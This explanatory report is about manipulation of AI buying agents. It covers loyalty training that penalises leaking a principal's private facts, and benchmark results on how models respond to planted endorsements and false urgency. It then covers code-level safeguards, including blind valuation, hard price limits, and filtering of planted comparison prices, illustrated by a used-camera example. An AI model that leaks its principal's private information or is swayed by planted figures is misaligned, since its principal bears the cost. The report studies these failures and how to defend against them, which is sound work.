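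The training used group relative policy optimization. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. For conversations with private information, a second language model plays the opponent. It sees the conversation but not the principal's private record, and tries to work out the private facts from the reply. The reward is

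reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

Usefulness and leakage both run from 0 to 1. A reply with a usefulness of 0.67 scores 0.67 if it reveals nothing and 0.17 if the opponent can recover every private fact. An unhelpful refusal scores 0, so the model can't do well just by refusing to answer.

For decisions, the researchers first determined the best option from the authorized evidence alone. They then added manipulative content, such as invented endorsements or false urgency, and rewarded the model as follows:

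reward = −1 + 1.5 × D + 0.5 × F

D is 1 for the best option and 0 for any other, and F is how well authorized evidence supports the stated reasons. Choosing the best option earns 1 if the reasons are fully supported and 0.5 if they are unsupported. Any other choice earns at most −0.5, even with fully supported reasons. This is close to training for judgment integrity, because the right decision stays the same when manipulative content appears.

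The researchers compared the trained models with the originals and with a prompt that told the original models to reason about loyalty. They also tried the prompt on two stronger commercial models:

| Model | Correct decisions, original | With loyalty prompt | After training | Leakage, original | With loyalty prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
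| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 87.4% | not trained | 11.3% | 12.5% | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 82.6% | not trained | 19.3% | 16.3% | not trained |

Training sharply reduced leakage in all three models and made their replies more useful. Most of the reduction remained when a different model played the opponent. Decisions improved less consistently. The prompt improved Qwen3-4B's decisions more than training did, but it hardly helped Marin-8B's. It slightly worsened GPT-5.5's decisions and slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's leakage.

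These gains didn't come from general ability. When Huang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics instead, it improved at mathematics but did worse on both leakage and decisions. Loyalty training did not reduce its scores on three mathematics tests or a test of story understanding, although the researchers checked only one trained model.

The trained agents still made two kinds of error. They sometimes declined to reveal a private fact but volunteered a supporting detail. When making decisions, they often discounted the invented claims but drew the wrong conclusion from the genuine evidence. Marin-8B, the best of the three models, still chose wrongly about one time in five. The share of well-supported reasons rose above 90 per cent, partly because the models gave fewer reasons.

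The tests used manipulative content fixed in advance, so they don't show how the agents would fare against a seller who kept trying new numbers. They also didn't separate the effect of numbers from that of endorsements and urgency.

A more basic limitation is the method's definition of a good decision. In the training data, the manipulative content never contains useful evidence, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it. A seller's list price may or may not be useful evidence. In the earlier camera example, an honest list price of $520 should raise the buyer's estimate from $400 to $424, while a random one should not change it. An agent that used only evidence from its principal would stay at $400 in both cases, and would miss a good purchase at $410 when the list price was honest.

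## Which safeguards around the model limit the damage?

The program around an agent can control which numbers the model reads and which deals it may sign, without having to determine whether any figure is an attack. For example, an agent might have to buy a used camera for at most $500 from a seller who opens at $560 but would accept $420. Without safeguards, the agent settles at $480, which is within its limit but costs its principal $60 more than necessary.

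### Valuing the camera before seeing the price

One protection is to estimate the camera's value before the asking price enters the context. A program looks up five recent sales of the same model, at $410, $425, $435, $445 and $460, and passes them to a model call that doesn't include the seller's message. The model values the camera at $435. Finding another one would cost the principal about $15 in time and delivery, so the program stores a reservation price of $450 and a target of $420. It passes the $560 offer to a second model call only after storing these limits.

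It would be cheaper to show the model everything and tell it to ignore the $560, but this seems to work badly. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared ignoring with withholding. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also removed those details to see how each model answered when it really didn't know them. The table shows the average distance from that blind answer, in log-odds of answering yes:

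| Instruction to a model that has seen the details | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted version further down | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions reduced some of the average advantage for particular groups, but they also changed decisions in unrelated ways, for example by making Qwen more likely to say yes.

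Withholding the information worked better. When the models saw how a fresh copy of themselves had answered the redacted question, they mostly adopted its answer and ended up closer to the blind decision than with no instruction. They were less reliable when they had to consult the copy on their own initiative. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in only 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 24 per cent, and 78 per cent of Qwen's requests revealed the person's gender through pronouns. In a separate test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1 followed the blind copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. A buying system should therefore use ordinary code to remove the price and store the valuation, so that the model can't leak the price or overrule the result.

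Christian and Mazor did not test prices, so the benefit for a buying agent is a prediction. The bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer some support. When the seller did not know the buyer's limit, buyers who knew the seller's limit got 32 to 37 per cent of the surplus, depending on the model, while buyers who didn't know it got 40 to 53 per cent. All five models did better without the seller's limit, even though it should have been the most useful number a buyer could have.

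A valuation also has to constrain the later steps. Takenami and colleagues tested buyers that had a target price before they saw any offer, but the buyers could exceed that target and still paid more after a high opening offer.

A blind valuation requires an extra model call, adds some delay and leaves out any information in the asking price. Leaving it out matters little when the other evidence is good. Suppose the estimate of $435 has a standard deviation of $20, and asking prices scatter around true values with a standard deviation of $100, as in the earlier camera example. Bayes' rule then gives the asking price a weight of 400 ÷ 10,400, or about 0.04, so an asking price of $560 should raise the estimate by only about $5. With the less certain estimate in that example, the rise would be $25. A program can add this correction after the blind valuation, so that the program, not the model,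 sets the weight of the asking price.

A blind valuation can also miss something about this particular camera. If the seller includes a lens worth $60, then $480 is a good price, but an agent with a fixed limit of $450 would reject it. The program could send a description of the lens, with all prices removed, to a new valuation call.

### Limits in ordinary code

A limit in a prompt depends on the model obeying it, whereas a program can compare the price with the limit before it lets the agent sign. How much this helps depends on the limit. Here is what four checks would do with the offer of $480:

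| Check | Highest price it allows | Result at $480 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's spending cap | $500 | Allowed |
| Profit check for a dealer who can resell the camera for $510, with $20 of costs | $490 | Allowed |
| Approval threshold | $470 | Waits for a person |
| Reservation price from the blind valuation | $450 | Refused |

The cap and the profit check prevent only deals that are worse than no deal. A purchase at $480 passes the check because the dealer would earn $10, even though the dealer could have earned $70 at $420. Even with the reservation price, the seller can still gain $30 by bargaining.

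These checks still stop the worst cases. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small seller model to maximize its profit, and in one version the average price rose above the untrained buyer's limit. Code that compared each price with that limit would have refused every deal above it. Liang and Xu, whose weakest models often signed loss-making contracts, call automated profit verification a necessary guardrail for such models. Their results show which models need the check, but they don't measure how well it works, because the study deliberately left out safeguards that firms use, such as cost databases and human sign-off. A profit check also needs accurate inputs. If the dealer's resale price of $510 came from the seller's own brochure, the program would approve a deal that loses money.

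Approval thresholds slow purchases down, and a seller who learns the threshold can avoid review by asking for $469. The person who approves the deal may also anchor on the $560 asking price, so the request should show the recent sales and the blind valuation first. Bansal and colleagues favor human control of high-stakes purchases but did not test it. They also describe Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed mandates for agents' payments. A signed mandate can prove that the principal authorized up to $500, but not that $480 was a sensible price.

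Code can also withhold the true limit from the negotiating model. *ACE* (2024) describes a negotiation coach whose practice opponent, built on GPT-4, conceded to its walk-away price too easily. The developers gave it a tougher false limit at the start and moved this toward the true one over several turns. For the camera, the program might give the negotiating model a limit of $425, then $440, and only later $450. The drawback is that a seller who needs $445 might leave before the agent can offer it.

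A buyer's opening bid can reveal the limit it is trying to hide. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports that language models' first bids often correlate with their private valuations, so the experimenters added random noise to the buyers' first bids. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, all the buyers had to open with nearly the same bid, between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached one with a budget of $40.11. The experimenters used both measures to make the seller's task harder, but a real buyer could use them for protection.

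A program can choose every price itself. In *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, a simple formula draws the counteroffer at random between two bounds, and the language model only writes the message. Anchoring can still occur, because the counteroffer depends partly on the buyer's latest offer.

### Prices from independent sources

The blind valuation needs prices that the seller did not choose. *LLP* (2025) describes a system that values second-hand goods by retrieving similar listings and giving them to a language model. It discards an estimate when the model's probabilities are spread too widely over possible words, so some items get no valuation. The market price statistics in *TERMS-Bench* could also supply such prices. Both papers show that the necessary data can be available, but neither tests whether a blind valuation protects an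 agent from a planted figure.

A competing offer is more useful than an estimate because the agent can accept it. If another shop offers the same camera for $440 including delivery, the program can lower the reservation price from $450 to $440, which reduces the most the agent can overpay from $30 to $20.

An interested party could supply the comparison prices too. Suppose the seller runs several shops under different names and lists the same camera in each for between $540 and $575, and the program mixes these listings with the five real sales:

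| Prices in the comparison | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five real sales | $435 | $435 |
| Five real sales and three planted prices | $452.50 | $480 |
| Five real sales and six planted prices | $540 | about $500 |
| Three planted prices counted as one, at $550 | $440 | about $454 |

The median resists a few planted prices better than the mean does, but it fails once they outnumber the real ones. With six planted prices, the reservation price would be $555, so only the principal's $500 cap would still limit the price. Counting each owner once nearly undoes the attack with three planted prices (last row), but only if the program can detect that the shops belong to the same person.

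The program should record where each figure came from: who published it, when, whether it was an asking price or a completed sale, and whether the publisher gains from a high number. It should exclude asking prices when enough completed sales exist. Leaving that judgment to the model would probably achieve little, since the reliability labels that Yang and colleagues added to search results barely changed which results models relied on. These records can still mislead, because a seller can buy its own cameras through other accounts, and those sales would look complete and correctly dated.

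Collecting more prices takes time and can worsen the agent's choice. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, customers generally did worse when the search returned more businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that contacted more businesses as the list grew, and it didn't choose better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that extra conversations fill the context and make the first proposal to arrive more likely to be poor. A program could avoid both problems by collecting three quotes itself and showing them to the model together in a short table. But the camera may sell to someone else while the program waits for the quotes.

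### Rerunning the decision with a different number

A firm can measure how far a number moves its agent by changing only that number and running the decision again. If the number is irrelevant, any effect it has on the decision is a flaw in the agent's judgment. If the number carries some information, the tester has to compare the shift with the shift that information justifies.

For the camera, the tester could script the seller's messages and record the agent's first counteroffer 100 times in each of four versions. The baseline has an opening price of $480, a part number ending in 480, and the five recent sales, including the one at $435. Each of the other versions raises one of these numbers by $80 or 80. Suppose the average counteroffer is $412 in the baseline and changes as follows:

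| Number that changes | Average counteroffer | Anchoring index | Justified index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price, to $560 | $428 | 0.20 | about 0.04 |
| Part number, to 560 | $414 | about 0.03 | 0 |
| One of five recent sales, to $515 | $424 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The justified index for the sale is 0.20 because raising one of five equally reliable prices by $80 raises their average by $16. If counteroffers vary with a standard deviation of $30, each difference has a margin of error of about $8. With that margin, the part number's effect could be due to chance, and the agent's response to the recent sale could be exactly right. But the opening price moved the counteroffer by $16, when about $3 would have been justified. This agent needs protection from opening prices, but a general instruction to distrust numbers could make it worse at using real sales.

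At five cents a run, the test costs $20, but detecting a $4 effect instead of a $16 one would take many more runs. The tester should also let each negotiation run to the end, because a shift in the first counteroffer may later grow or disappear.

Buecheler and colleagues take some useful precautions when measuring price-equivalents. They balance the order of the products and add harmless sentences to check whether extra text alone has an effect. They also warn that an agent that always picks the first product will choose each one half the time, which looks like indifference. The tester can notice this only by examining the results separately for each position.

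A firm could run a similar comparison during a real purchase. Before paying $480, the program would give a second copy of the agent the same file without the seller's prices and ask for the most it would pay. If the answer were $440, the program would refer the purchase to a person because of the $40 gap. This is a proposal based on Christian and Mazor's use of blind copies. It would add a model call to every purchase and raise false alarms when the seller's price was good evidence of the item's value.

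Testing in advance can't cover every number a seller might try, and an update to the model can make old results obsolete.

### Sealed offers and other market rules

Marketplaces can weaken anchors by changing what agents see before they name a price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a risk of making offers public. In its double auction, 11 buyer agents and 11 seller agents posted prices that everyone could see. Once one side had posted a price, the first GPT-5.4 agent to respond from the other side opened at its reservation price, the worst price it could accept, in all but one case. That offer left it no profit, though it could have opened with a price more favorable to itself and conceded later.

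Struski and colleagues call this anchoring, but an agent that opens at its own limit is not moving toward the other side's number. The presence of an offer seems to have mattered more than its size. The pattern partly reversed with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, where some agents opened at their limits when they went first. These results suggest a reason to hide offers, but the experiment did not test whether hiding them would help.

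Simultaneous offers are one way to hide the opening price. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, both agents named a price at the same time and traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The agents still conceded toward each other's offers, and preliminary tests with alternating offers gave similar results. This is probably because the game had up to six rounds, so each agent had seen the other's price by the second round.

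A single round would prevent this but lose more deals. For the camera, a bid of $440 and an ask of $430 would give a price of $435. If the buyer bid $430 and the seller asked $440, there would be no deal, even though the buyer would have paid $450 and the seller would have taken $420.

An agent can ask several sellers of the same camera for sealed quotes. Suppose their lowest acceptable prices are $420, $435 and $460. If the lowest quote wins but the buyer pays the second-lowest, each seller does best by quoting its true minimum, and the buyer pays $435. If the buyer pays the winning quote instead, every seller has a reason to add a margin. The seller with the $420 minimum might quote $450 and lose to the seller with the $435 minimum, who quotes $445. The buyer then pays $10 more, and the camera comes from a seller who valued it more. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*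 (2026) describes the same kind of loss in markets where AI agents bid to answer users' prompts.

Agents also seem to handle the second-lowest rule better. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models as buyers in the equivalent auctions, where the highest bid wins. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash strayed further from the theoretical bid when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, bid almost exactly as theory predicts. These auctions contained no planted figures. Sealed quotes are also less useful for used goods such as cameras, because their condition varies.

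Randomizing the order of listings stops sellers from buying the best position, but an agent that favors the top of the page will still favor whichever listing lands there. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 agents chose among 20 carriers for 30 days. Shuffling the list had no clear effect on how strongly business concentrated on a few carriers. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. The study did not measure anchoring, but it suggests that adding a useful number can help buyers more than shuffling the listings.

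Marketplaces could also require standard price fields. A listing for the camera would have a field for the total price including delivery but none for a crossed-out price, so the agent would compare $480 with $440 without seeing the claim that the camera "used to cost" $700. This would also hide genuine former prices, which can be useful to the shopper. Structured listings don't guarantee protection either, since the best-seller claim in the audit by Buecheler and colleagues influenced the model Jev more in structured listings than in ordinary text.

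Letting agents exchange only numbers does not reliably help either. Liang and Xu found that removing conversation raised GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the surplus from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, but shifted the division toward sellers for the stronger Gemini models. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah and colleagues had agents bargain without words over a price between $225,000 and $235,000. Every model opened at $225,000 as a buyer, and two of them revealed their reservation prices early as sellers through their offers alone.
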